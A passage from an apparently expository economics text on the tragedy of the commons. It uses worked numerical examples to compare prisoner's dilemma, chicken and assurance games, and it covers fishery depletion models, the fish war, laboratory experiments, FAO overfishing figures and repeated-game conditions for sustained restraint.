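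So a group that can keep outsiders away is better off than one that cannot, even if its members have no rules about how much each may take. Eight users who can exclude outsiders keep 128 cents that open access would have destroyed, but they still lose another 196 cents through their own overuse. Common property in the full sense has both a boundary and rules for its members, and it has to deal with both losses.

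### Prisoner's dilemma or chicken

The same rule gives a user's best reply to what the others put in. Because X is the user's own x plus the others' total, the best reply is (72 − others' total)/2. If the other seven put in 4.5 tokens each, or 31.5 together, the best reply is 20.25 tokens for anyone who has that many. If they put in 8 each, the best reply is 8. If they put in 72 or more together, the best reply is to put in nothing.

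In the eight-user game, each user takes less as the others take more, because there is less left worth taking. No amount is therefore a dominant strategy. In the herders' game, by contrast, adding an animal gained its owner the same sum whatever the neighbours did.

A model with only two moves hides this, and its results depend on which two amounts the modeller picks. Suppose each user can put in either 4.5 tokens (holding back) or 8 (taking more). T and R are a user's rents from taking more and from holding back when the other seven all hold back. P and S are the rents from the same two choices when the other seven all take more. T is 8 × (18 − 0.25 × 39.5) = 65 cents, and the same formula gives R, P and S.

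| Amounts allowed | T | R | P | S | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 or 8 | 65 | 40.5 | 16 | 12.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4.5 or 10 | 76.25 | 40.5 | −20 | −2.8 | Chicken |
| 8 or 10 | 15 | 16 | −20 | −12 | No dilemma: 8 always pays more |

When users choose between putting in 4.5 and 8, the payoffs are in the order T > R > P > S. A user gets a higher payoff by putting in 8 however many of the others do the same, and the game also meets all three of Molander's conditions for a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

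When users choose between 4.5 and 10 tokens, the last two payoffs change places. If everyone puts in 10, the resource holds 80 tokens and each token earns 3 cents, 2 cents less than it would elsewhere, so each user is 20 cents worse off than if they had all stayed away. A user who puts in 4.5 while the others put in 10 loses only 2.8 cents. Game theorists call a game with this order, T > R > S > P, chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each driver wants the other to swerve, because the one who swerves loses face, but would rather swerve than crash.

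The border between the two games lies at about 8.4 tokens. If the larger amount is below that, a user always does better by taking it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above that, the resource becomes so crowded when everybody takes the larger amount that a user would do better by taking the smaller one. The resource is the same in both cases, so whether a fishery is a prisoner's dilemma depends on which catches are being compared.

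Chicken leads to a different kind of bad outcome. When the choice is between 4.5 and 10, a user gains by taking 10 if four or fewer of the others do, and loses if five or more do. In equilibrium, five users take 10 and earn 21 cents of rent each, while three take 4.5 and earn less than 10 cents each. The total rent is 135 cents, close to the 128 of the full game. The three hold back without any rule requiring it, and the game does not determine which users they will be.

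This gives users a reason to commit early. In the 25-token version, suppose one user could irrevocably put in all 25 tokens before the rest chose. The other seven would each do best by cutting back to about 5.9 tokens. The early user would earn 37 cents of rent instead of 16, while the others would earn less than 9 cents each and the group's total would fall from 128 cents to 97. Buying an oversized boat has the same effect if it convinces the neighbours that its owner will have to fish hard to pay for it.

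### The case for an assurance game

In an assurance game, each player does best by holding back if the others hold back, and by taking more if they take more. In the two-player notation, R > T and P > S, and both players prefer R to P. There are two equilibria, one in which everybody holds back and one in which nobody does.

Runge (1981), in *Institutions and Common Property Externalities*, a doctoral thesis in agricultural economics, argued that grazing land presents herders with this game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a herder overgrazes whatever his neighbours do, so it makes no difference whether he knows what they will do. That is true only if the neighbours' cattle add a fixed sum to his costs without changing the cost of adding another animal to his own herd. Runge thought this implausible because, on a crowded range, each of his animals costs more to feed as the neighbours' herds grow.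 His best herd size then depends on theirs. Runge quotes the economists Dasgupta and Heal, who had also denied that the commons is formally a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

Runge therefore saw uncertainty about what others will do as the main cause of overgrazing. Herders who expect their neighbours to hold back gain by doing the same, while those without that confidence will, in the words of the thesis, "get while the getting is good". A custom or rule that tells each herder what to expect of the others could then prevent overgrazing with little or no outside enforcement. Runge also argued that if herders always gained by breaking a shared rule, communal systems should have collapsed quickly, yet Dahlman had estimated that the English open fields lasted at least a thousand years. In a later article, *Institutions and the Free Rider*, Runge added that the prisoner's dilemma helps to explain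 how institutions break down but not why people set them up.

Grossman and Cole prefer an assurance game because herders, unlike prisoners, can bargain over their payoffs. They object that a model in which defection is dominant from the start leaves out the possibility of bargaining, though they do not claim that herders will always succeed.

### Does talking change the game?

Runge was right that users choosing how much to take usually have no dominant choice, and the eight-user game is an example. Each token the others put in lowers a user's return on each of his own tokens by a quarter of a cent, so the value of his next token depends on how many they put in. But the lack of a dominant choice does not make a game an assurance game, since chicken has none either.

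The eight-user resource can't become an assurance game, whichever two amounts users choose between. In an assurance game, taking more becomes more attractive as the others take more. Here it always becomes less attractive, because each token the others add lowers the return on a large amount by more than it lowers the return on a small one. Confidence that the others will hold back therefore has the opposite effect from the one Runge described. If a user is certain that the other seven will keep to 4.5 tokens each, that user earns the most by putting in 20, which brings about 102 cents of rent instead of 40.5.

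Runge's thesis instead adapts its payoffs from a well-known game about a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, whether at the ballet or at the dog races. Applied to two herders, these payoffs mean that a herder who overgrazes earns less beside a careful neighbour than beside another overgrazer. It's hard to see how grazing could produce that result, since a careful neighbour leaves more grass.

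Runge also objected that economists usually solve games of this kind by having each herder treat the neighbours' herds as fixed, when a herder who changes his own herd in response to the others should expect them to do the same. The objection has some force. If eight users with 10 tokens each started by putting in 4.5 and then replied to what the others had done in the previous round, they would never settle at 8 each, but would all put in 10, then 1, then 10 again. So uncertainty about the others is a problem even in the eight-user game, but removing it would bring the users to a total of 64 tokens, and they want to be at 36.

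An assurance game can arise when people lose something by breaking a rule that others are keeping. Runge relied on this too, quoting the economist Thomas Schelling on the "pain of conspicuousness" that comes with ignoring a convention. Suppose that the eight users agree on 4.5 tokens each, that the only alternative is 8, and that anyone who breaks the agreement feels a loss of standing worth 5 cents for every other user who has kept it. Breaking it alone is then worth 65 − 35 = 30 cents, which is less than the 40.5 from keeping it. If all the others have broken it, a user who does the same loses no standing and gets 16 cents, compared with 12.9 for keeping it. The payoffs are in the order R > T > P > S, and each user keeps the agreement unless at least six of the other seven break it.

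The agreement and the loss of standing have changed the game but not the resource, so Runge's model describes a pasture where a rule already works. It explains well why such a rule can last for generations without much policing. It explains less well how herders arrive at the rule, which is the same gap Runge criticised in the prisoner's dilemma. The users do have a reason to want a rule, since each would earn 40.5 cents under it instead of 16, but this reason is just as strong in the prisoner's dilemma.

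A similar doubt applies to Grossman and Cole. A promise to take 4.5 tokens does not change what the tokens earn, and Ostrom points out that standard theory treats such "cheap talk" as irrelevant. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements with and without fines, and players who could talk earned far more than the theory predicts. This is some evidence for Grossman and Cole, because it suggests that people already dislike breaking promises when they start the game. Whether talk is enough then depends on the particular people and what they think of one another.

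Cole, Epstein and McGinnis (2014) concede in a footnote to *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture* that the outcome may still resemble a prisoner's dilemma, depending on trust and communication. But they have a good reply to the charge that the assurance game assumes institutions the plain pasture lacks, which is that Hardin's pasture was already full of institutions. His herdsmen own their cattle, the grass belongs to whoever's cow eats it, and buyers and sellers can rely on contracts. Without secure ownership, a herdsman would have little reason to turn his cattle loose where somebody else might claim them, and without a market he would have little use for a larger herd. The temptation to overgraze therefore depends on rules as much as any reason to hold back does.

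So there is no natural game that herders play before any rules exist, and neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the assurance game can be assumed as the starting point. Which game applies depends on what a particular herder, under the rules and customs in force, would gain by taking more while everyone else held back. If the herder would gain a good deal, even after counting the fines and the neighbours' anger, confidence that the neighbours will hold back will not save the pasture.

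Some shared work is an assurance game even without the help of custom. A canal might carry water only if each of ten farmers clears his own stretch. If nine have done so, the tenth gets water by clearing his, but if any of the others has not, his digging is wasted. Nobody can gain by being the only one to shirk, because his own fields stay dry too. This is a problem of provision, the upkeep of a resource, and Runge's reasoning fits it better than it fits appropriation, the taking of grass or water. Most canals are less strict, since a farmer near the source may get water even if the stretches below him are blocked.

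### What each game implies for policy

If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to make taking too much less profitable and keep it that way. In the version where users put in either 4.5 or 8 tokens, a 25-cent fine is enough if it is always imposed, because a user who is the only one to break the limit gains 24.5 cents. But real users choose how much to take, and one with enough tokens could put in 20, gain about 62 cents and still profit after paying the fine, so the penalty has to grow with the amount taken.

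A charge of 7.875 cents a token, which is what each token costs the other users when the group's total rent is highest, would lead all eight users to choose 4.5 tokens of their own accord. They would dislike it, because after paying the charge each would keep only 5 cents of rent, compared with 16 when there was no limit. Each would have the full 40.5 cents only if the 283.5 cents raised by the charge went back to them in equal shares. Ambec, Garapin and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons*, examined an access fee combined with a subsidy, which in theory reduces use without hurting the users. A quota of 4.5 tokens each gives the same result without moving any money, provided somebody can count the tokens.

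In chicken, a few users will hold back voluntarily, but users disagree over who should. A rule that decides this by turns, by lot or by assigned places may be easier to agree on than a general limit, since nobody wants everyone to overuse the resource. Such a rule will not by itself reduce use to the best level. Preventing users from committing early to heavy use also helps, for example by limiting the size of boats before anyone buys a bigger one.

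A user gains 35.75 cents by taking 10 tokens when nobody else does, but only 5.5 cents when four others already do. An official who set the fine in an overused fishery by what users were gaining from their last excess would therefore set it far too low to keep everybody within the limit. The temptation to cheat is greatest when everyone else obeys, as on Kuhn's pasture and in the version with 4.5 and 8.

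In an assurance game, a rule becomes easier to keep as more people keep it. A short period of strict enforcement, or reliable news of what others are doing, can move a group from the equilibrium where most people break the rule to the one where most keep it, and enforcement can then relax. Runge accepted that an outside authority may have to step in where herders cannot coordinate their expectations well enough, but he considered heavy permanent policing wasteful. The group can also slip back if a scare convinces enough people that the rule is collapsing, because they will then stop keeping it.

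An official who wrongly assumes that users need only reassurance may do harm. In the eight-user game, if the official convinces each user that everyone else is keeping to 4.5 tokens, but there is no penalty for putting in more, each user has a reason to put in 20.

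## How overuse today shrinks tomorrow's harvest

The eight users' resource refilled before every round, so heavy use in one round did not reduce the resource in the next. But in a fishery, a fish caught this year will not breed, so each year's catch depends on how many fish everyone left in the water in earlier years. Users who take too much can lose the harvest as well as the rent, and sometimes they lose the resource for good.

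### The harvest a stock can sustain

Logistic growth is the simplest description of a growing population. A small population has plenty of food and space, so it grows by a steady percentage each year. Growth slows as the habitat fills up and stops at the carrying capacity. If B is the stock, K the carrying capacity and r the growth rate of an uncrowded stock, the yearly growth is rB(1 − B/K).

In a made-up fishery with a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, a stock of 100 tonnes grows by 36 tonnes a year, a stock of 500 by 100 tonnes and a stock of 900 by 36. If people take exactly the yearly growth, the stock stays the same, so the largest catch they can repeat every year is 100 tonnes, from a stock of half the carrying capacity. Fisheries scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

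To add the boats, Li and colleagues use the standard model that grew out of Gordon's work. Each boat catches a fixed fraction q of the stock, which they call its catchability. Suppose that q is 1% a year, a tonne sells for $1,000, and a boat costs $2,000 a year, including what its crew could earn elsewhere. On an unfished stock of 1,000 tonnes, a boat lands 10 tonnes a year and sells them for $10,000. More boats join and the stock shrinks until a boat's revenue only just covers its cost. This happens at a stock of c/(pq), where c is the yearly cost of a boat and p is the price of a tonne, which is 200 tonnes in this example.

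| | Stock (tonnes) | Boats | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest rent | 600 | 16 | 96 | $64,000 |
| Largest catch | 500 | 20 | 100 | $60,000 |
| Open access | 200 | 32 | 64 | 0 |

Under open access, 32 boats land 64 tonnes a year from a stock of 200 tonnes. Eight boats could land the same catch from a stock of 800 tonnes, because each boat catches more when fish are more plentiful. Sending most of the boats home would not restore the stock immediately. Even with no fishing at all, it would need about four and a half years to grow from 200 tonnes to 600.

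### Depletion and extinction

Open access reduces this stock to a fifth of its natural size but does not wipe it out, because the scarcity that eliminates the rent also makes further fishing unprofitable. If the stock fell to 100 tonnes, a boat would bring in $1,000 and cost $2,000 to run, so skippers would leave and the stock would recover. It would die out only if 40 or more boats kept fishing at a loss.

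That protection weakens when fishing costs fall or fish prices rise. If a boat cost $500 a year instead of $2,000, or a tonne sold for $4,000, boats would keep joining until the stock fell to 50 tonnes, which yields only 19 tonnes a year. As the cost approaches zero, so does the stock. Even at $2,000 a year, if $1,500 of that pays for the boat and $500 for running it, an owner who cannot sell the boat will keep fishing until the stock falls to 50 tonnes, though nobody would build a new boat at that point.

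The model also assumes that each boat's catch falls in proportion to the stock, which is a poor assumption for fish that gather in schools. Suppose a crew with sonar can always find the remaining school and lands 5 tonnes a year whether the sea holds 900 tonnes or 90. The boat earns $5,000 either way, so its owner has no financial reason to stop. Once there are more than 20 boats, they catch more than the stock can ever grow in a year, and the stock shrinks to nothing while every crew still makes a profit. A rare species that swims among a common one is in similar danger, because selling the common fish covers the cost of the trip.

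An official can make the same mistake with a fixed quota. A quota of 100 tonnes a year matches the growth of a stock of 500 tonnes. If a bad spring reduces the stock to 450 tonnes, the stock grows by only 99 tonnes, the harvest is still 100, and next year's growth is smaller still. The decline starts slowly and speeds up unless somebody notices and cuts the quota.

Some stocks also have a minimum viable size, below which deaths outnumber births, perhaps because the survivors have trouble finding mates. If the minimum here were 250 tonnes, fishing that would otherwise have reduced the stock to a stable 200 would wipe it out. Users rarely know this minimum. *Dilemmas, coordination and defection*, a paper in the US Forest Service's research collection, models this uncertainty and finds that it encourages overuse. Both of the model's Nash equilibria end in a tragedy of the commons, though one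 is worse than the other.

### The great fish war

Under open access, skippers have no reason to think beyond this year's earnings. But two countries that share a fishing ground both expect to fish there next year, so each has some reason to leave fish in the sea. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modeled how two such countries would behave. They had international conflicts over fishing rights in mind, though they conceded that real conflicts involve more than their model covers.

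The model measures the stock on a scale where an unfished sea holds 1. Next year's stock is whatever the users leave, raised to the power alpha, a number between 0 and 1. If alpha is 0.5, next year's stock is the square root of what they leave, so 0.25 grows back to 0.5. The users have log utility, so a 1% larger catch is worth the same to them whatever the catch's size. Their discount factor, beta, also between 0 and 1, is the weight they give next year's payoff relative to this year's. In this example, beta is 0.9, and a, the product of alpha and beta, is 0.45.

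If a user leaves 1% more fish in the sea, next year's stock is alpha per cent larger, and so is the user's catch if everybody takes the same share of the stock as before. That gain is worth a times as much to the user today as a 1% larger catch now. The gains in the following years are worth a², a³ and so on, and the whole series adds up to a/(1 − a), or about 0.82. A user therefore does best when the stock left in the sea is 0.82 times the user's own catch.

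A manager who controls the whole fishery lands 55% of the stock and leaves 45%, the share *a*. When two rivals split the catch equally, each lands about 35.5% of the stock, which leaves 29%, a share of *a*/(2 − *a*). Each rival values next year as much as the single manager does, but half of whatever a rival saves will go to the other.

With alpha at 0.5, the stock settles at a level equal to the share of it that users leave unharvested each year, which is 0.45 under joint management and 0.29 under rivalry. The joint manager harvests 55% of a stock of 0.45, or 0.248 a year, and the rivals together harvest 0.206, about 17% less.

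The loss in catch is delayed. If joint management broke down when the stock was at 0.45, the rivals would together land 0.319 in the first year and 0.257 in the second, both more than the 0.248 they landed each year under joint management. Their catch would not drop below 0.248 until the third year, so anyone who judged the fishery by its landings would think for two years that the breakdown had helped it.

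The fish war can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country must commit permanently to catching either 27.5% of the stock every year, which is half the joint manager's catch, or 35.5%. Payoffs are scaled so that 110 is as good as a 10% larger catch every year than 100. A country then gets 110 (T) if it alone takes the larger share, 100 (R) if neither does, 90 (P) if both do and 85 (S) if only the other does. As in the eight-user game, the result depends on which two amounts the modeller compares. A country free to choose any share would take nearly 40% if its neighbour took 27.5%.

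*Fish Wars*, a later paper, extends the model to any number of countries and to coalitions. When n countries act separately, each still wants the stock left in the sea to be 0.82 times its own catch, so together they leave a share a/(n − (n − 1)a) of the stock.

| Users | Steady stock | Steady total catch | Catch compared with joint management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.248 | 100% |
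| 2 | 0.29 | 0.206 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.141 | 57% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.084 | 34% |

Impatience can also shrink the stock, even when private ownership removes the rivalry. A single owner with a beta of 0.5 would leave only a quarter of the stock, less than two patient rivals do, and would end up with a smaller catch than theirs. Li and colleagues point out that if other investments earn more than the stock's growth rate, a sole owner may do best by selling every fish and investing the money.

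Two assumptions limit how well the fish war model applies to real fisheries. First, Levhari and Mirman have each user respond only to the current stock, so neither can punish the other for past overfishing. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, dropped that assumption and worked out when users who respond to the past can reach an efficient outcome. Second, small stocks grow very quickly in the model. A stock of 0.0001 grows a hundredfold in a year, to 0.01, so the fish never die out, however many rivals join in.

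In the fish war, the stock shrinks towards zero as the number of rivals grows, but this does not happen in every model. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several populations that share one resource. One has a policy that rewards its members for consuming less when the resource runs low. The rest are "greedy", with governments that each choose how much to extract to get as much as they can. In one equilibrium, the resource level falls as greedy populations are added but never reaches zero, even with a very large number of them, provided the responsible population's policy is strong enough. Greedy governments get nothing from a depleted resource, so each stops short of depleting it. There are also equilibria in which the others already extract so much that no government could save the resource by cutting back alone. The result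 is purely mathematical and assumes that governments can see how much is being extracted, which is hard with fish.

### When regrowth is fast enough

How quickly a resource grows back can decide whether there is a dilemma. Suppose that each tonne left in the sea becomes g tonnes by next season, and that n users then share the harvest equally. A user who leaves a tonne gives up 1 tonne now and gets back g/n tonnes next season. If g is greater than n, even a selfish user will leave it, provided they don't mind waiting. If g is between 1 and n, leaving a tonne benefits the group, but the user who leaves it loses. This is the herders' game, with g in place of the damage d. In the made-up fishery, even an uncrowded stock grows by only about half in a year, so g is at most about 1.5 and two users are enough to create the problem. Grass that recovers in a few weeks can be shared by more users before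 the problem arises.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, built a game in which the stock in each round depends on how much players took in the round before. In their model, if the resource regrows fast enough, there is no dilemma because selfish players in equilibrium preserve it indefinitely. At lower regrowth rates, they use it up.

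They then measured how willing people were to follow a rule that cost money to obey, and had them play the game in a laboratory. Groups preserved the resource only if it regrew fast and they had enough rule-followers. In a 2013 version of the paper, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov reported that grouping people by their willingness to follow the rule helped with managing the resource.

In their model, selfish players need no help when regrowth is fast, so it is a little surprising that the rule-followers mattered there. One likely reason is that the resource did not grow back once it fell below a certain level. One player's restraint is wasted if the others push the stock below that level, so holding back is worthwhile only for a player who expects enough others to do the same. This resembles Runge's assurance game and may be why a few people who keep rules for their own sake could make such a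 difference.

Other experiments with growing resources also suggest that more than biology determines how much is left. Buechel, Dubois and Fuerer (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment, with the plan published before data collection, in which heavy use reduced what was available later. People held back less when others shared the decision, and more when the resource was easier to sustain. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people drew on a stock that grew continuously. Different pairs settled at different stock levels, and simple rules of thumb left about as much stock as the best equilibrium did. How aggressively people played depended on the starting stock, which is a reason to let a damaged stock recover before reopening it.

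### A resource that players could destroy

In the models above, users know what their harvest will do to the stock. Real users often face a risk instead, such as the chance that one more bad year will destroy a fishery. Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, built that risk into a laboratory game. In each round, the chance that the players would destroy the resource rose with the total they took. Below a certain total, the "safe zone", the chance was zero.

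A made-up example shows why players ought to have stayed in the safe zone. Suppose the eight users have 25 tokens each and the resource is safe at totals up to 40 tokens, while a larger total destroys it with a chance of one in 200 for every token in the total. At 40 tokens the group earns a rent of 320 cents, almost the maximum of 324, and each user gets 40 cents. A user who puts in 18.5 tokens instead of 5 earns about 86 cents, the most possible in that round if the others stay at 5, but creates a 27% chance of ending the game. With ten more rounds to come, that user risks 400 cents of future rent, so the expected loss is 107 cents, against a gain of 46. Selfish players with a long game ahead therefore need no fines to keep within the limit, provided that each expects the others to do so.

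Where the equilibrium itself carried a significant risk of destroying the resource, Walker and Gardner's players destroyed it in every case, mostly quite fast. Another version also had a completely safe equilibrium with close to the largest possible rent. Some groups moved towards it but didn't stay there, and the resource was gone in the end. Unlike the herders, these players had a better equilibrium available, so their failure was at least partly one of coordination. If two players leave the safe zone, the others have less of a future to protect and so less reason to hold back.

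Part of the trouble was that players could not talk to each other. In *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, Muller and Vickers (1996) repeated the experiment and got the same rapid destruction. When they then let groups talk face to face, three of the five groups stayed in the safe zone and the other two quickly destroyed the resource. Muller and Vickers thought that success depended heavily on whether a leader emerged in the discussion. Five groups are too few to estimate how often talking would save a resource, but they show that it can. In *Linking Appropriation of Common Resources and Provision of Public Goods*, Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2013) write that common-pool experiments frequently end in collapse. They found that collapse became less common when they tied taking from the resource to contributing to a shared benefit.

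Players in laboratory experiments knew at what point overuse became dangerous, which fishing crews do not. A village that depends on one fishing ground should be more careful than the players, though, because it has far more to lose than the few dollars they lose when they destroy a resource.

### How common overfishing is

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) classes a stock as overfished when it is below 80% of the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3* (2025). In the made-up fishery, that threshold is 400 tonnes, and open access would push the stock down to 200 tonnes.

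The FAO's 2026 report on world fisheries found that 37.6% of stocks were overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). A year earlier, the FAO had put the share at 35.5% and said that overfishing was increasing by about 1% a year, according to The Star's *Over one third of global marine fish stocks still overfished* (2025). In *Five takeaways from the FAO’s SOFIA Report 2026*, written for a body that certifies sustainable seafood, Wyke (2026) attributes part of the latest rise to new methods and newly included stocks.

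The long-term decline in fish stocks is much clearer than the latest drop. The share at sustainable levels fell from 90% in 1974 to 64.6% in 2019, according to older FAO figures reported by Just Food. The 2026 report's figure of 62.4% can't reliably be called a record low because it isn't directly comparable with the older ones. Those covered about 500 stocks, while the 2026 report covers 2,665, mostly because the FAO now counts separately many stocks it used to group together. For example, it now counts European hake in the Mediterranean as twelve stocks instead of one.

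Large stocks are in better condition than small ones. By weight, 72.6% of landings come from sustainable stocks, and Wyke reports that 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable. All 15 monitored stocks in the Antarctic are sustainable, compared with only 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. The FAO credits management for much of this difference. Manuel Barange, who directs its fisheries division, told Mongabay that poor management was a bigger problem than illegal fishing, and that managing low-value stocks such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". The regional comparison is only suggestive, because the Antarctic is also remote and expensive to fish, and in the open-access model high costs protect a stock even without management.

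The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), which attributes this to ecological limits and to good management of some stocks. The total can stay steady while individual stocks decline, because fleets that deplete one stock can move on to another.

The FAO's figures also don't measure the waste that Gordon cared about. The made-up fishery yields 96 tonnes a year whether the stock is 400 or 600 tonnes, but at 400 the catch takes 24 boats instead of 16, which cuts the rent by a quarter, from $64,000 to $48,000. The FAO would still not class the 400-tonne stock as overfished.

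## When repeated use can sustain restraint

The two countries in the fish war plan for the future, but neither makes its restraint next year depend on how the other fished this year. Neighbours who share a bay or a pasture can respond to each other's past behaviour. A herder who overgrazes this summer has something to lose if the others will respond by overgrazing next summer, even where nobody can collect a fine.

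In the early 1950s, John Nash commented on Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described a strategy now called the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. He noted that the strategy is an equilibrium if the game goes on indefinitely.

### How patient users have to be

Under the grim trigger, everyone in a group keeps to a limit until someone exceeds it. After that, they all return permanently to the overuse of the one-round game. Each user earns R per round before the breach and P per round after it. In the round of the breach, the offender earns T by taking the most profitable amount.

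Let beta be the discount factor, as in the fish war. A user who keeps to the limit gets R + beta × R + beta² × R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − beta). A user who breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + beta × P/(1 − beta). Multiplying both sums by 1 − beta shows that keeping to the limit is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − beta)T + beta × P, which rearranges to:

beta ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

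In Ostrom's meadow, T is 11, R is 10 and P is 0, so beta needs to be at least 1/11, or about 0.09. A herder who overgrazes gains 1 that season and loses 10 in every later one, so even a very impatient herder holds back.

Restraint is harder to sustain in the eight-user game. At the group's best total, each user puts in 4.5 tokens and earns 40.5 cents of rent. For a user with enough tokens, the most profitable breach is to put in 20.25, which earns 102.5 cents. In each later round, everyone puts in 8 tokens and earns 16 cents. The breach gains 62 cents once and costs 24.5 cents in each later round, so beta must be at least 62/86.5, or 0.72. If users could choose only between 4.5 and 8 tokens, T would be 65 and a beta of 0.5 would be enough, so the two-move version understates the beta that restraint requires.

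For n users, R is 324/n, P is 1,296/(n + 1)² and T is 81(n + 1)²/n². Putting these into the condition gives a threshold of (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n). The table applies when each user has at least 27 tokens, the number needed for the best breach when there are two users.

| Users | Gain from one breach, in cents | Loss in each later round, in cents | Lowest beta that sustains the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
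| 2 | 20.3 | 18 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 45.6 | 29.2 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 62 | 24.5 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 73.1 | 13.3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

If each round lasts a year, eight users can sustain restraint even if they discount the future at 39% a year, but a hundred users can do so only if they discount it at less than 4%.

### Why a larger group needs more patience

The gain from a breach grows with the group because each user bears less of the damage, but it levels off near 81 cents. Past a handful of users, adding more mainly reduces what each one stands to lose. A hundred users share the same 324 cents a round that eight do, so each has only about 3 cents to lose.

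In the herders' game with d = 3, by contrast, the lowest discount factor, beta, that sustains restraint never rises above a third. A herder gains 1 − 3/n by adding an animal and loses 2 in every later season, however large the group is, so the lowest beta is 0.26 for ten herders and 0.33 for a hundred. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) makes the general point that the required discount factor need not rise with the number of players, as long as the gain from cheating is bounded and each person's benefit from cooperation doesn't shrink towards zero. Size by itself is therefore a poor explanation of failure. A large village with a proportionately large forest may need no more patience than a hamlet with a small one, provided that everybody can see what everybody else takes. Wolitzky thinks this condition is extreme for large groups.

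### Who can afford to wait

A discount factor reflects both how much people care about next year and how likely they are to be there. A skipper who values next year's catch at 95% of this year's and has a 90% chance of still fishing the same bay has a beta of about 0.86. If the chance is 50%, beta is about 0.48, too low to sustain the best limit even with a single partner.

In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom contrasts villagers who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters with trawlers that can move along the coast when the local fish are gone. People also give less weight to future benefits when they are so poor that they may not have enough food this year, or when they fear that outsiders will destroy the resource anyway.

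The condition has to hold for every user. If one of the eight users has a beta of 0.6, that user will break the limit of 4.5 tokens and set off the collapse, even if the other seven are patient. The group might do better with a looser limit. At 6 tokens each, users earn 36 cents instead of 40.5, giving up a ninth of the rent, but a user gains only about 20 cents by breaking the limit. The required beta drops to 0.50, so the impatient user will also keep to the limit.

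### Cooperating while enough others do

The strict grim trigger cannot sustain restraint in a group that includes someone who will never hold back. Michael Taylor's *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987) analyses conditional cooperation in the repeated dilemma, where a player's cooperation need not depend on everybody else cooperating.

Suppose that three of the ten herders add an animal every season whatever happens, and each of the other seven holds back as long as the remaining six do. Each free rider earns 0.1 a season, and each of the seven loses 0.9, which is less than the 2 each would lose if all ten overgrazed. If one of the seven adds an animal, that herder gains 0.7 once and loses 1.1 in every later season, so the seven will hold back if beta is at least 0.39. Four herders could also sustain restraint, but they would have to be much more patient. Three could not, because holding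 back would leave them worse off than general overgrazing.

The arrangement works only if every member of the core is indispensable. If each herder were willing to hold back as long as five of the other six did, any one of them could free ride by adding an animal without ending the others' restraint, and all seven would want to be the one who did.

Ostrom describes conditional cooperators who differ in how much free riding they will tolerate. The least tolerant reduce their contributions first, which disappoints those who are slightly more tolerant, and they reduce theirs too. Unless people can talk or stop the decline in some other way, only the most determined are still contributing at the end.

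### A known last season

Suppose selfish villagers know that a new dam will flood their pasture in five years. In the fifth season they have no future grazing to protect, so everyone overgrazes. Since this will happen regardless of what they do in the fourth season, overgrazing in the fourth brings no later penalty, and everyone overgrazes then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first. Selfish players will therefore show restraint only if the game has no known end. Restraint can survive even when the game is likely to end soon, provided beta is still high enough after accounting for that likelihood.

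People don't carry this reasoning all the way back to the first round. Ostrom reports that in experiments where players contribute to a shared fund, over 70% give nothing in an announced last round, but contributions start much higher. Isaac, Walker and Williams compared games of 10, 40 and 60 rounds and found that contributions decline more slowly in longer games. One possible reason is that a player who isn't sure how selfish the others are can gain by cooperating for a while.

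A group can also escape the unravelling if it can expel people. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can support cooperation even when the number of rounds is fixed. The paper addresses the objection that expulsion may hurt the remaining members if they would rather not shrink the group. Users of a common-pool resource have the opposite problem, because they can gain by shrinking it. If seven of the eight users expel the eighth, each of the seven can earn 46 cents instead of 40.5, so they have a motive to expel honest members as well as cheats.

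### Catches that nobody sees

The threshold of 0.72 assumes that the other users notice every breach. If they notice only half, the expected loss from a breach is half as large, and the eight users need a beta of 0.84. If they notice one in ten, the eight users need 0.96, the same as a hundred users who notice every breach.

Often the users can see only the state of the resource. They know that the water table has dropped, but not whether someone's pump or a dry year caused it. They could agree to punish everyone whenever the level drops below some mark. Wolitzky explains why this fails in a large group. If the mark is low enough to avoid false alarms, one person's pumping will almost never trigger the punishment, so the threat deters nobody. If the mark is higher, natural variation will keep triggering it. The patience needed to make such collective punishment work grows almost exponentially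 with the number of users. Separate records of each person's use avoid most of this problem, so a meter on every pump may do more for cooperation than a better estimate of the aquifer's level.

### Mistakes, droughts and innocent neighbours

Under the grim trigger, an honest mistake ends cooperation permanently, just as a deliberate violation does. Suppose that each user has a 1% chance each season of seeming to break the limit, perhaps because somebody miscounts the catch. The first false alarm then takes about thirteen seasons on average with eight users, but usually comes within two seasons with a hundred.

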